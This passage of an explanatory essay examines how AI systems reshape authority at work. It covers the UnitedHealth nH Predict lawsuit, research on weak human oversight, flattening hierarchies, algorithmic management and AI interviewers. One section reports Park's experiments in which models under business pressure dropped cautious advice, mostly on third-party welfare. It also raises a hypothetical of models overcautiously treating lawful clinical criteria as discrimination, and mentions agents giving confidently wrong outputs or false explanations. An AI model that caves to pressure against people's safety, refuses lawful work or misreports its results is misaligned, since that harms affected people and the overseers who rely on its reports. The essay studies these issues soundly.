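The plaintiffs' *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) alleges that UnitedHealth set a target of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the predicted number of days, and that it disciplined and dismissed employees who deviated. Applied to a single predicted stay of 20 days, the margin would be less than five hours. InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial* attributes the target to internal documents described by the health news outlet STAT. UnitedHealth has called the prediction tool merely "a guide".

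UnitedHealth Group gives a very different account in its *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026). It says that about 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, may approve care but not deny it. Only physicians can deny coverage, and naviHealth has about 122 of them. According to the company, they review each patient's clinical information before denying coverage and do not rely on nH Predict.

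Even on this account, the tool has some influence. Coordinators use it to help schedule their reviews of whether a patient still needs to be in the facility, although they make the final decision on the dates. An early prediction could therefore bring forward the review at which a coordinator refers the case to a physician, who may then end coverage.

The plaintiffs' often-repeated claim that nH Predict has a 90% error rate is based on their belief that patients win more than 90% of appeals against denials. But patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the success rate of appeals cannot give the error rate for all denials, let alone for the tool's predictions. The plaintiffs also claim that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal, but that figure comes from a study of insurance sold on the Affordable Care Act marketplaces, not of Medicare Advantage.

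The US health department's inspector general has published better figures on appeals, covering requests to 19 insurers in June 2024 for admission to nursing facilities. The insurers denied 12% of requests, and patients or providers appealed 18% of those denials, according to PALTmed's *OIG report finds Medicare Advantage plans overturned 95 appealed SNF admission denials* (2026). The insurers reversed 95% of the appealed denials, so at least 17% of all denials were reversed. NaviHealth denied 14% of the requests it handled, and insurers reversed 97% of its denials that were appealed, according to the American Hospital Association.

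These figures are weak evidence about nH Predict, because UnitedHealth says coordinators stopped using it for admission requests in May 2023. If that is right, the figures cover denials that physicians made themselves. Some reversals may have followed new medical evidence. Even so, a physician's decision could still be overturned when challenged.

Most of the plaintiffs' original claims have failed because federal Medicare law overrides them. The remaining claims concern whether UnitedHealth broke its written promise that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions. A magistrate judge's *Order* (2026), issued on 9 March in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, left open whether the nH Predict tool makes those decisions. The order required UnitedHealth to hand over records of how it evaluated, paid and disciplined the coordinators and physicians involved. It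 also cited a Senate report that the company's denial rate for care after a hospital stay had more than doubled since UnitedHealth began using the contractor naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The timing suggests a link, but it doesn't show which of the two caused the rise, because UnitedHealth adopted them together.

The court had not yet decided whether the case could proceed as a class action, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*. In its *Minute Entry* (2026) for 1 September, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to disclose their experts. No court has yet decided whether staff were pressured as alleged.

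### Can a human reviewer make a bad system look acceptable?

Ben Green, one of the two researchers behind the lending experiment, thinks that requiring human review can make matters worse. His paper *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. He argues from the experimental evidence that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect. They accept bad advice, reject good advice and rarely know which they are doing.

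His more serious objection is that the policies give flawed systems legitimacy. Suppose a welfare agency wants to buy software that flags many honest claimants as fraudulent. Officials might reject the software if it decided cases alone, but a promise that a caseworker will make every final decision could persuade them to accept it. If the caseworker then approves almost every flag, the promise has helped get the software adopted without protecting the claimants. When the errors are discovered, the agency and the vendor can blame the caseworker.

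Green wants agencies to justify using the algorithm and to produce evidence that the planned form of human oversight works. The public and its representatives would review the justification and evidence before the agency could go ahead. He does not propose that agencies simply remove the caseworker.

Some field evidence suggests that human reviewers do better than Green's argument implies. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a technical fault had produced some wrong risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the score was wrong. They also had the caller's allegations and the family's records, which gave them grounds for doubting the score.

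*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Baum and colleagues, 2024) offers a more theoretical reply. It accepts that putting a person in the process achieves little by itself, and sets out four conditions for effective oversight. The person must be able to change the outcome, understand enough of the situation, control their own conduct and intend to do the job properly. On this view, a policy that doesn't provide these conditions needs improving, but its failure doesn't discredit human oversight in general.

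Someone could also argue that a weak reviewer is better than none. In Anthropic's experiment, the testers stopped six commands that the automated check had missed. Green objects that the promise of human review can change which systems agencies buy. If it persuades an agency to buy a system it would otherwise have refused, claimants may be worse off than if nobody had promised review. How often this happens is unclear, because researchers seldom see what an agency would have done without the promise.

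Under Green's proposal, a committee that approves oversight plans could come to approve them as routinely as a developer approves commands, but his demand for evidence still seems right. Human review can work, as it did at the hotline, but it can also fail among trained professionals, as it did in the mammography experiment. An organisation cannot know which to expect without testing its own reviewers.

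### When review changes the outcome

Zheng, Pan and Lan (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science*, call an approval step "ceremonial" unless the person can inspect the evidence and objections, ask for further checks and actually override the recommendation. Their paper proposes a framework without testing it, but the experiments and the lawsuit similarly suggest that a reviewer needs time, information, competence and the freedom to refuse.

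Having more time to review an action helps only if the approver uses it to think. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested designs that made people think before accepting an AI's suggestion, for example by having them decide for themselves first. These designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than explanations did, but participants liked them less. An organisation could require this extra step for a few plans or irreversible actions if it stopped asking people to approve everything else, but not for hundreds of commands a day.

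A person approving an AI's recommendation needs information that helps them find errors, and an explanation from the same AI may not do that. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues gave clinicians predictions from deliberately biased AI models. The predictions reduced diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and adding images that explained them did not significantly limit the harm. The child welfare hotline staff in Allegheny County had more useful information, because they could see evidence about the family that did not come from the risk score.

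A competent reviewer knows the subject well enough to disagree with the AI. General training in AI is a poor substitute for that knowledge. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 trial by Qazi, Ali and colleagues, tested 44 doctors who had all completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. Those who received advice with errors planted in three of six cases scored about 73% on diagnosis, compared with 85% for those who received advice without the errors. An employer could test its reviewers by adding known errors to the work they check and counting how many they catch. Airports already test baggage screeners this way, by inserting images of fake weapons into X-ray scans.

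The reviewer must also be able to refuse without being punished, and her refusal must take effect. Zheng and colleagues point out that a reviewer may identify a problem yet have no authority to stop the work. At naviHealth, by the company's account, a coordinator could extend a patient's stay on her own, but ending it required a physician. This arrangement would protect patients well if staff could use it freely, but if the plaintiffs are right about the 1% target, a coordinator who approved a longer stay was risking her job.

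## Who gains the authority that managers and staff lose?

When a manager or employee loses authority, it may go to executives, front-line staff, the colleagues who configure an agent, or the outside vendor that trained the model. Software can shift authority between people without making any final decision itself. If the plaintiffs are right about naviHealth's 1% target, for example, its care coordinators lost authority to the managers who set that target as well as to the prediction tool.

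### Ambassadors and nurses

*The distinct effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on firm organization* (Bloom, Garicano and colleagues, 2013; published in *Management Science* in 2014) argues that easier communication moves decisions up a hierarchy, while easier access to information moves them down. It uses ambassadors and nurses as examples. A century ago, an ambassador to a distant country could decide matters of war and peace because consulting the government at home took too long. Governments took back most of those decisions when communication became faster and easier. Nurses can now diagnose many complaints that once required a doctor, because they have better access to information.

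Their explanation is based on a worker's choice between learning to solve a problem and asking someone else. Suppose a factory worker needs five hours to learn how to fix a fault, while each question about it takes half an hour of the plant manager's time. Learning the repair saves time overall if the fault will occur more than ten times. If better software cuts the learning time to one hour, learning saves time after only two faults, so the worker settles more problems himself. If learning still takes five hours but a messaging system cuts each question to six minutes, learning saves time only after 50 faults, so he leaves more decisions to the manager.

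Bloom and colleagues tested this on manufacturing firms in America and Europe. Some plants had enterprise resource planning (ERP) software, which brings a company's data on orders, stock and finance into one system. Their managers had about 0.19 standard deviations more autonomy over investment, hiring, products and sales than managers of otherwise similar plants. Managers of plants with an intranet, which makes communication easier, had about 0.19 standard deviations less. A plant with both would show almost no net change in its managers' autonomy, even though each technology had shifted some decisions.

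Firms that already trusted their plant managers might have been more willing to buy ERP. To test this, Bloom and colleagues used each firm's distance from Walldorf, the German town where SAP, the leading ERP vendor, has its headquarters. Firms closer to Walldorf were more likely to have the software, probably for reasons unrelated to trust. Estimates based on distance also linked ERP to more autonomy for plant managers, although distance was a weaker predictor of adoption than the researchers wanted.

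An AI agent can make information easier to get for both staff and executives. A nurse can ask it about an unfamiliar drug, and a hospital executive can ask it what every ward did last week. Its effect on authority therefore depends partly on what each person is allowed to ask it.

Executives gain authority when an agent tells them directly what middle managers used to report. In *AI agents need middle managers too*, Lee describes such an agent at 01.AI, the company he runs. It can read all corporate records and communications, and his colleagues call it "Kai-Fu's Boss AI". It once found that two teams had spent three months building the same feature without anyone noticing. Lee already had the formal authority to stop one of the teams, but he couldn't use it until he knew about the duplication.

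Lee sells AI, and one success doesn't show what the system missed. He also recalls that Google tried to do without middle managers in the early 2000s. Expense reports and staff disputes soon overwhelmed Larry Page, its co-founder, and Google brought the managers back within months. An executive who takes over everyone's decisions may have to accept an agent's summaries unread, which would pass real authority to the agent.

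Some evidence also suggests that authority moves down. Harvard researchers studied 50,000 software developers and found that those using GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, spent less effort on project management and more on writing code. Less skilled developers benefited most because they could fill gaps in their knowledge without a manager's help, according to Business Report's *Less managing and more doing*. *Collaborative Work Management Technologies and Managerial Intensity in U.S. Corporations* found a similar pattern with older software. Firms had fewer managers per employee and were more decentralised after they adopted tools for shared work.

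When staff ask their manager fewer questions, they may be making more decisions themselves, or they may be following the AI. Analysts at the cybersecurity firm eSentire seem to have kept the decisions in a ten-month trial of GPT-4. ITPro's *How the rise of the AI ‘agent boss’ is reshaping accountability* reports that the 45 analysts asked GPT-4 more than 3,000 questions, and only 4% were requests for a recommendation. Most were requests to interpret data or edit text. But GPT-4 only answered questions in that trial, and an agent that could act on an alert would have left the analysts fewer decisions.

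### Advisers help beginners, agents help experts

*Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) compares autonomous and non-autonomous AI in a model where less knowledgeable people do routine work and pass the problems they cannot solve to more knowledgeable people, called solvers. Non-autonomous AI can only help with those problems, while autonomous AI can also do routine work by itself.

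Non-autonomous AI helps the least knowledgeable people most, because it answers their questions without competing for their jobs. The most knowledgeable do better with autonomous AI, because they can direct many agents at once. The effect of autonomous AI on everyone else depends on how much it knows. If it knows only as much as a routine worker, it pushes some people from routine work into problem solving, and the least knowledgeable may be worse off. If it knows as much as a problem solver, some problem solvers have to go back to routine work, but the least knowledgeable gain cheap expert help. People whose knowledge exactly matches that of an autonomous AI are always worse off.

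The figures in Ide and Talamàs's illustrations show why experts gain. Suppose each agent attempts one problem a day, and an expert needs half a day for each problem it passes to her. She has time to supervise about three agents if they solve 42.5% of problems unaided, and 13 if they solve 85%.

Total output is higher with autonomous AI, because AI that may only advise leaves some computing capacity idle. In this model, a law that restricted AI to giving advice would reduce inequality but also lower output.

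The model is about jobs and pay, so it has little direct bearing on who has the right to decide. It also assumes that an agent asks for help when it cannot solve a problem. ITPro reports that in a 2025 survey by Asana, a maker of work-management software, six in ten of the knowledge workers who managed agents said that "confidently wrong outputs" made their jobs harder. If an agent presents a wrong answer as finished work, the expert may never learn that there was a decision to make. With thirteen such agents, she would have a larger team but less control over its work than the arithmetic suggests.

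### Fewer managers, larger teams

Ewens and Giroud (2025) found in *Corporate Hierarchy* that American public companies have cut layers of management after adopting AI. They worked out the layers from the online résumés of 7 million employees at more than 3,100 firms, which had ten layers on average. Babina and colleagues (2023) had reported a similar pattern in *Firm Investments in Artificial Intelligence Technologies and Changes in Workforce Composition*, before agents were in wide use. Firms that invested in AI came to have a larger share of junior staff and a smaller share of middle and senior staff.

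Organisations have continued to cut management layers. In a Korn Ferry survey of 15,000 professionals, 41% said their organisation had done so in the past year, according to SUCCESS's *AI Is Flattening Management*. Citigroup went from 13 layers to eight, according to iDNES.cz's *Šéfů ubývá, AI přibývá. Firmy ruší střední management, sází na umělou inteligenci*.

Teams have grown too, though unevenly. According to Harter's *Span of Control*, which uses data from the polling company Gallup, the average American manager had 12.1 direct reports in 2025, up from 10.9 in 2024. The median stayed at about five or six, so a minority of very large teams caused most of the rise. Only 13% of managers led 25 people or more.

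AI is at most one cause of this. SUCCESS's *Middle Managers Are Disappearing* reports that at 8,500 small businesses analysed by the payroll company Gusto, the number of staff per manager rose from just over three in 2019, three years before ChatGPT's release, to nearly six in 2025. Axios' *Middle managers fade as AI rises* (2025) reports that restaurants and other service businesses started the trend because wages and interest rates had risen.

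An organisation chart also doesn't show who took over the departed managers' decisions. Korn Ferry found that 37% of employees who had lost managers felt directionless, which doesn't suggest that they gained much authority. In a separate analysis cited by SUCCESS, 72% of executives found the cuts stressful because they had to take on coaching and feedback alongside their own work. Some of these executives probably also took over decisions they did not want.

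Farach (2026), in *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital*, models how large teams can become when AI takes over some of a manager's work. He divides the time a manager spends on each employee into a routine part, which AI can reduce, and a part for consequential decisions that still need a person. If those decisions take 5% of a manager's time per employee, she can manage at most 20 people, however good the AI becomes. If they take no time, the model sets no limit on team size. Farach, who works at Microsoft, assumes this minimum time per employee and has not measured it. He adds that researchers would have to test separately whether it applies to people who supervise agents.

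The team under each expert may need to shrink before it grows. In the model of *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (2025), early AI either reduces the number of front-line staff or lets firms hire less skilled people, who need more help from experts. Each expert then oversees fewer people until the AI is good enough to reduce the need for help. A firm that cuts layers of its hierarchy before then could lose its experts when they have the most exceptions to handle.

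### The people who configure agents

Some employees now direct AI agents, review their work and answer for the results, often without a manager's title or pay. At Daytona, an AI start-up with 30 people, each of the 16 engineers oversees about five agents, according to Entrepreneur's *Workers Are Managing AI Bots*. Conversely, in a Financial Times column that The Irish Times republished, human resources specialists agreed that companies would not cut the pay of managers who replaced half their staff with agents.

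A person who supervises five agents may not control them. Brian Elliott, a former executive at Google and Slack, told the Financial Times that he had learnt to run no more than two or three agents at once. Agents work fast and run continuously, and they often fail without an error message.

Someone who sets an agent's rules may have more influence than the person who watches it work. Suppose a finance analyst configures an agent to pay any invoice under $5,000 without approval. Her one decision then applies to thousands of invoices that department heads used to approve. Sinda Khenine, an engineer at Electrolux, told Business Insider that she now chooses models and gives them context and rules, work that Entrepreneur describes as management. Some companies also let chatbots approve minor tasks for staff, according to SUCCESS. Employees there no longer have to wait for a manager, but whoever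 wrote the chatbot's policy has decided what they may do.

Few studies have examined how much authority people gain by setting the rules for AI agents. Of the 2,025 knowledge workers in Asana's survey, a third did not know whom to contact when something went wrong with AI. A 2025 Wharton report found that a third of enterprises had no individual role accountable for AI. These figures, both from ITPro, suggest that many organisations have not decided who should hold this authority. Someone in those organisations still sets the rules, perhaps without realising how many of other people's decisions the rules affect.

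### What a vendor's training rules out

The analyst who configures an agent can work only within the limits of its model. Vendors use alignment training to steer their models towards values such as honesty and avoiding harm. Park tried to measure the range of recommendations that a model can still produce after this training, called its "behavioural feasible set". A customer can shift a model's recommendations within that range by changing its instructions, but cannot widen the range without access to the model's internal parameters.

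Suppose a food company asks a model whether to halt production because contamination is rising, though still below the legal limit. The model recommends halting 90% of the time. A manager who wants the opposite advice must first bring it to the point where both answers are equally likely. Park measures the size of that change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares two sets of probabilities. If the model's original probability of recommending a halt is p, the change is

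½ ln [1 / (4p(1 − p))]

This gives 0.51 nats when p is 0.90, 1.61 nats when it is 0.99 and 2.76 nats when it is 0.999. Raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 therefore adds about as much to the manager's task as raising it from 0.90 to 0.99.

A nat is a unit of information, like a bit, but it uses natural logarithms instead of base-two logarithms. One nat is about 1.44 bits. Here it measures how easily an observer could tell the changed model from the original if she saw a series of recommendations without knowing which version produced them. The changed model recommends halting half the time. If the original did so 90% of the time, each recommendation from the changed model multiplies the odds that she is looking at the changed version by a geometric average of 1.67. The factor is 5 if the original figure was 99%, and nearly 16 if it was 99.9%.

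In Park's model, alignment training limits how far instructions can shift an AI system's recommendations. If reversing a recommendation requires a shift of 1.61 nats and the limit is one nat, no instruction will achieve it. Customers cannot observe this limit, and it need not correspond to any setting the vendor chose. Park could test only whether AI systems changed their recommendations under pressure.

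Park wrote 20 business scenarios about physical safety, honesty, privacy, fairness, personal autonomy and the welfare of third parties. Each offered a cautious option, in line with vendors' published values, and another that served the company's interests. Park ran each model on every scenario 50 times without pressure and 50 times under each of three kinds of pressure, which stressed duties to shareholders, a financial crisis or competition from rivals. He counted a reversal when a model that chose the cautious option at least half the time without pressure chose it less than half the time under pressure.

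Two of the models were versions of Meta's Llama 3.1, one from before alignment training ("Base") and one from after it ("Instruct").

| Model | Scenarios where it favoured caution without pressure | Reversals under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Base | 10 of 20 | 20 of 30 (66.7%) |
| Llama Instruct | 19 of 20 | 5 of 57 (8.8%) |
| GPT-5 mini | 20 of 20 | 15 of 60 (25.0%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 of 20 | 1 of 60 (1.7%) |

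Training made Llama more cautious and its position much harder to change. Neither GPT nor Claude ever reversed its position on physical safety or honesty. They differed most on the welfare of third parties, where GPT reversed in 78% of cases and Claude in 11%.

The figure for Llama Base probably exaggerates how well the model responded to the company's needs. Across all 20 scenarios, it chose the cautious option 49% of the time, which is close to chance. A model that answered at random would count as reversing in about 44% of Park's tests, so some of the flexibility that training removed may have been inconsistency. The comparison also covers all the training between the two versions, including training to follow instructions, so it cannot isolate the effect of the vendor's values.

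Other limits make the results for the commercial models less conclusive than they look. Park used small models and deliberately short prompts, whereas a real company might supply pages of evidence and policy. He tested models that give advice, not agents that act. Fifty answers are also too few to distinguish between very high probabilities, since a model that chose caution 99% of the time would still choose it in all 50 answers in about 60% of tests.

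In a second experiment, Park asked both versions of Llama to rank five groups by priority in decisions such as cutting costs or moving a factory. The groups were shareholders, employees, customers, local communities and those concerned with sustainability. Each version produced 400 rankings. Llama Base put shareholders first in 69% of its rankings and customers first in 8%. Llama Instruct put shareholders first in 28% and customers first in 42%.

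Training changed which groups the model favoured but made it barely more balanced. Park gave each group points for its rank, then added up how far each group's share of the points was from an equal share. The total was 0.316 before training and 0.300 afterwards. A company that adopted either version without testing it would also adopt priorities its board had never discussed.

Park's experiment shows Llama's default priorities, but he did not test whether the company could override them with a simple instruction to put employees first. By his formula, reaching equal weights might need as little as 0.05 nats, far less than reversing a recommendation at 90%. The formula gives only a minimum, so the real requirement could be higher.

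### Are the vendor's limits a good thing?

Many people would be glad that the models refused to change their advice about contaminated food. In most of Park's scenarios, a reversal meant accepting more risk to others for the company's benefit. A model that any customer could persuade to be less cautious would also help managers who intended harm, or a government trying to bypass officials who might refuse its orders. Park accepts that when a vendor tightens these limits, it also rules out some legitimate advice. He gives the hypothetical example of an organisation that the law requires to allocate scarce medical resources by clinical criteria, but whose model treats this as discrimination. A limit meant to protect patients could then interfere with a lawful decision about their care.

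Companies can also choose another vendor. GPT reversed in 15 of 60 cases and Claude in one, so a customer that wants more flexibility has some choice, but less on safety and honesty, where neither model changed. A company that can afford the engineers could instead run an open model such as Llama on its own computers and train it to its own priorities, which would move authority from the vendor to those engineers. Park's study did not cover this option.

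Managers can also ignore the model's advice, so a vendor has real authority over a decision only to the extent that they follow it. Park suspects that they will often follow it on contested matters, because doing so settles an argument that nobody wants to have. Over time, the organisation might get worse at settling such arguments itself. Nobody has tested this, but if it happened, switching vendors would be less useful, since managers would still want to use a model to avoid the argument.

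Vendors can also change an arrangement after a customer has adopted it, as Anthropic did when it made its automated check the default. A vendor's decision, and any errors it introduces, affect all its customers at once. Park recommends that companies treat each model update as a change in governance and repeat their tests.

### Do cheap agents spread power or concentrate it?

Agents let small companies do work that once required a large staff. Khenine, who is starting an AI business alongside her job, said building it alone would have been "10 times harder" without agents. Kim and Koning studied nearly 2,900 start-ups backed by the investor Y Combinator between 2020 and 2024, as well as tens of thousands of other companies. HRD's *Will AI-native firms require fewer workers?* reports that firms built around AI had about 25% fewer workers than peers at comparable or higher valuations. Valuations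 reflect what investors expect, so it is too early to say whether these firms will take business from larger rivals.

Large companies, however, are adopting agents faster. McKinsey found that 40% of companies with at least $1 billion in revenue used agents widely, up from 27% a year earlier, The Irish Times reported. The share among smaller companies stayed at 22%. The gap may close if small firms are just slower to start, but it could persist if the best agents remain expensive or if using them well requires specialists whom only large firms can afford.

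Ide and Talamàs assume that every firm can rent the same AI at the same price. Even so, autonomous AI in their model benefits the most knowledgeable people, and unequal access would add to that advantage. Small firms may also depend more on vendors than large ones, because they are less able to train an open model or negotiate special terms.

Human attention may limit how much power money can buy. In Farach's model, AI at first widens pay gaps between managers of different skill, because the most skilled gain capacity fastest. If consequential decisions take every manager the same minimum time, the others eventually catch up and the gaps close, but if no decision needs a person, the gaps keep growing. These results assume a fixed group of managers. A rich company could hire more people to make its decisions, but it would have to share some authority with them, which it would not have to do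 with agents.

Power could also spread across more companies while becoming concentrated among fewer people within each one. If agents let a start-up operate with 15 people instead of 20, it may be able to challenge a much larger rival, but five fewer people would have a say in what it does.

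## How do people behave when an agent directs or decides their work?

Before companies had AI agents, many used software to assign work or to monitor, evaluate or discipline workers. Researchers call this algorithmic management. *Algorithmic Management*, a history of the concept, traces it to a 2015 study by Min Kyung Lee and others, who examined how ride-hailing drivers worked under instructions from an app. Later researchers found similar methods in warehouses, offices and online freelance marketplaces.

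### Six ways to manage through software

Kellogg, Valentine and Christin (2020), in *Algorithms at Work*, reviewed this research and identified six mechanisms, two for each of a manager's basic tasks.

| Task | Mechanism | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Directing | Recommending | Uber pressed drivers to go home when three passengers in a row reported feeling unsafe |
| Directing | Restricting | Uber hid a passenger's destination until the driver accepted the trip |
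| Evaluating | Recording | Warehouse scanners logged lateness and time spent searching the wrong bin |
| Evaluating | Rating | One company combined reviews by managers, peers and clients into a single score for each contractor |
| Disciplining | Replacing | Ride-hailing platforms removed drivers whose average rating fell too low |
| Disciplining | Rewarding | A sales company turned parts of the job into a game |

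Foremen and office managers did all of this too, but software can do it continuously and in much finer detail. UPS calculated that saving each driver one minute a day could be worth almost $15 million, which gave the company a good reason to record small delays.

Workers often cannot tell why the software gives a particular instruction. Amazon stocked its warehouses by putting items wherever there was space, so staff could not work out where anything was. When the system broke down, they had no way to find the goods.

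Software can also remove the manager a worker would have appealed to. A supervisor might excuse a worker who was late because of a sick child. Kellogg and colleagues found that when decisions were fully automated, workers often got fewer exceptions and had nobody to explain a penalty to them.

An AI agent could bring back some of this negotiation, because it can hold a conversation and change its plans. For example, it could rearrange the week's shifts after a worker explains why they need Tuesday off. But workers cannot rely on an exception that the agent may forget, as Luna forgot its handbook, or that its principal may cancel. The conversation would also give the employer a record of the worker's private reasons.

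### Assistant, arbiter and manager

For *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 American workers about the AI systems they used at work. Each interview lasted about an hour and a half and included a demonstration of the system. The systems were mostly diagnostic aids, loan-approval programs and scheduling software, not AI agents, but the interviews are relevant because they concern who makes a decision and who has to answer for it.

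The six healthcare workers used AI as an assistant. They made the final decision and were responsible for it, so they mainly wanted help checking the AI's suggestions. One radiologist wanted the software to warn him when a scan's quality made its result less reliable. He also thought experts and trainees needed different explanations, though the software treated them alike.

For the five finance workers, the AI was an arbiter. It approved or refused loans, and the staff told customers the decision. The researchers classed the other five as working in management, although two were crew members at a chain. For these five, the AI acted as a manager. It assigned work or made recommendations that colleagues expected them to follow.

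### Answering for a refusal

Accountability-authority asymmetry arises when a person must answer for an outcome that an AI system in effect decided. A bank employee told Lee and colleagues, "They're not asking the system why they were denied; they're asking me."

A loan officer in the same study had two clients who were friends in very similar situations. The system approved one and refused the other. He had no authority to change the result, and could only say that he didn't know why and was sorry. He saw teaching clients how to qualify for a loan as part of his job, but the system gave him answers such as "no" and "refer with caution", without the information he needed to explain them.

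Bank staff also had to deliver bad news when people at head office made the decisions, but those people could give a reason or reconsider an unusual case. Two branch managers told the researchers about customers who had gone bankrupt after medical trouble or a natural disaster. The managers thought these circumstances should count, but the system gave them few ways to record an exception.

When software decides loan applications, staff may experiment with what they enter. One banker wanted to know "which levers" would turn a refusal into an approval, and some workers described changing inputs by trial and error. Such experiments could help a customer who had left out a relevant source of income, but they could also teach staff to present applications in whatever form the software accepts, whether or not the borrower can repay.

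An agent that explained its refusals might make these conversations easier, but only if it gave the real reason. A fluent but false explanation could lead a customer to fix the wrong problem. Even with an accurate explanation, the loan officer would have to answer for a decision she could not correct.

Supervisors can face the same problem. Lee and colleagues cite *Caught in the Loop*, a 2026 study by Özdemir and others, which found that frontline supervisors took the blame for results of algorithmic management that they could neither fully understand nor contest.

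### When a recommendation becomes an instruction

A recruiting director told Lee and colleagues that his team usually followed the AI's recommendation unless someone had a very strong reason not to. Only people who disagreed with it had to explain themselves to the team. This differs from automation bias because a recruiter may notice that a recommendation is poor and still follow it to avoid an argument.

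An experienced recruiter may think another applicant is slightly better than the one the AI recommends, but accept the recommendation because the difference seems too small to justify a meeting about it. Her employer then records the case as one in which she and the AI agreed. After many such cases, the AI looks more reliable than it is, and disagreeing with it becomes even harder.

At the chain, a visitor came weekly to check that the crew were following the scheduling system. One crew member said the crew followed it for a while after each visit and then went back to working as they liked. A supply chain analyst elsewhere had no patience with this sort of behaviour, since ignoring the system "breaks everything for everyone else". Both attitudes make sense, because the analyst could see how one person's choice affected the others, while the crew saw little beyond their own assignments.

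The same crew member missed his managers and colleagues, "because there is so much less interaction" since the system arrived. Staff had used those conversations to ask questions, learn how the place worked and negotiate exceptions. Now he wondered why one colleague was always assigned to the bar. He suspected that the system favoured faster workers, but he couldn't check. An explanation of a single shift would not have helped him much, because his complaint was about a pattern over many weeks.

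Sixteen interviews are too few to show how common any of this is. Each of the three roles also came mainly from one sector, so the interviews cannot separate the effect of an AI's role from the differences between hospitals, banks and other workplaces. The researchers did not interview the customers or the executives who chose the systems. They also did not observe the workplaces before the AI arrived, so something else, such as staff cuts, may have caused the drop in contact between colleagues.

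### Agents that stand in for a manager

Some executives have also tried AI agents that imitate a particular manager. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026) call these systems "manager clone agents" in *When Your Boss Is an AI Bot*. Developers train them on a manager's messages and past decisions so that they can attend meetings, answer staff or approve requests in the manager's name.

In six workshops, thirteen managers and ten workers wrote short stories about working with AI clones of managers, then discussed them. They mostly accepted clones as a supplement to a human manager. One manager imagined letting her team act within set limits after asking the clone, while she still made the larger decisions. Others thought staff might make requests to a clone that they would not dare make to their boss.

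Workers resisted AI clones of their managers when the clones replaced personal contact. One worker asked why he should respect a manager who couldn't be bothered to work with him. Another said her weekly updates were a chance to impress her boss and earn a promotion. Managers and workers also disagreed about which contact mattered. A vice president wanted a clone to handle the induction of new staff because it was repetitive, but an early-career designer thought new employees would particularly want a person at that stage.

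Managers and workers both worried about blame. One manager imagined returning to find people held him responsible for things his clone had said. One worker expected to take the blame herself if she revised her work on the clone's advice and the revision went wrong. A clone could thus leave both the manager and the worker with more accountability than authority.

These were imagined situations, and people may misjudge how they would react to a new technology. Hu and colleagues also put managers and workers in the same sessions, which may have made some workers more guarded. To counter this, the researchers rotated the speaking order and encouraged workers to challenge the managers.

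### An AI interviewer for 70,000 applicants

*Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) reports a large field experiment on how people behaved when they met an AI in a position of some power. The researchers worked with PSG Global Solutions, a firm that recruits staff for other companies. They randomly assigned applicants for entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. The agent disclosed that it was an AI. Human recruiters reviewed every interview and made every hiring decision, and the applicants knew this.

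The firm received 70,884 applications. The researchers randomised 67,056 of them, and the comparison between the AI and human interviewers covers 53,660, according to *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026).

The firm's recruiters expected the AI to do worse, but it did better:

| Outcome | AI interviewer compared with human interviewer |
|---|---|
| Job offers, among all applicants | 9.73% against 8.70%, a rise of 12% |
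| Starting the job, among all applicants | 18% more likely |
| Staying at least a month, among all applicants | 17% more likely |
| Starting the job, among those who accepted an offer | 6% more likely |
| Staying at least a month, among those who accepted an offer | 6% more likely |

Offers rose by about ten for every 1,000 applicants. This accounts for most of the roughly 19% rise in the number who started and stayed, which combines a 12% increase in offers with a 6% increase among those who accepted. The 6% figure is therefore the better guide to how people behaved after accepting the job. It may mean that the AI's interviews helped recruiters choose more suitable people, rather than making anyone more loyal. In either case, an AI interview does not seem to have put new staff off the work. In the 2026 version of their paper, Jabarian and Henkel add that the people hired were no less productive.

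The AI kept to the interview guide slightly better than the recruiters did. By the researchers' measure, 42% of its interviews were comprehensive, compared with 39% of the recruiters'. Recruiters also gave higher scores to applicants whom the AI had interviewed. Part of that difference may come from how they reviewed the interviews, because they scored those applicants from a record but had spoken to the others themselves. Reviewing took them about twice as long when the AI had conducted the interview, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*.

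The results come from one recruitment firm, one country and one kind of job. The firm supplied the data but had no role in the analysis. After the study, Jabarian accepted an unpaid advisory position there. The experiment also concerned a single conversation, so it cannot show how hard people would work after months under an AI supervisor.

### Why some people prefer the AI

When applicants in Jabarian and Henkel's experiment could choose their interviewer, 78% picked the AI. Convenience probably explains some of this, because eWeek reports that they could book an AI interview sooner. But applicants with lower language and analytical scores were more likely to choose the AI, which suggests that some hoped for an easier or less judgemental interview.

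They may also have expected fairer treatment from the AI. In a survey of applicants, 3.30% of those interviewed by the AI reported gender discrimination, compared with 5.98% of those interviewed by a person. Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *A Brave New World of Hiring*, also found several cognitive biases in human recruiters' assessments but not in an AI's. An applicant who has met a prejudiced interviewer could reasonably prefer an AI.

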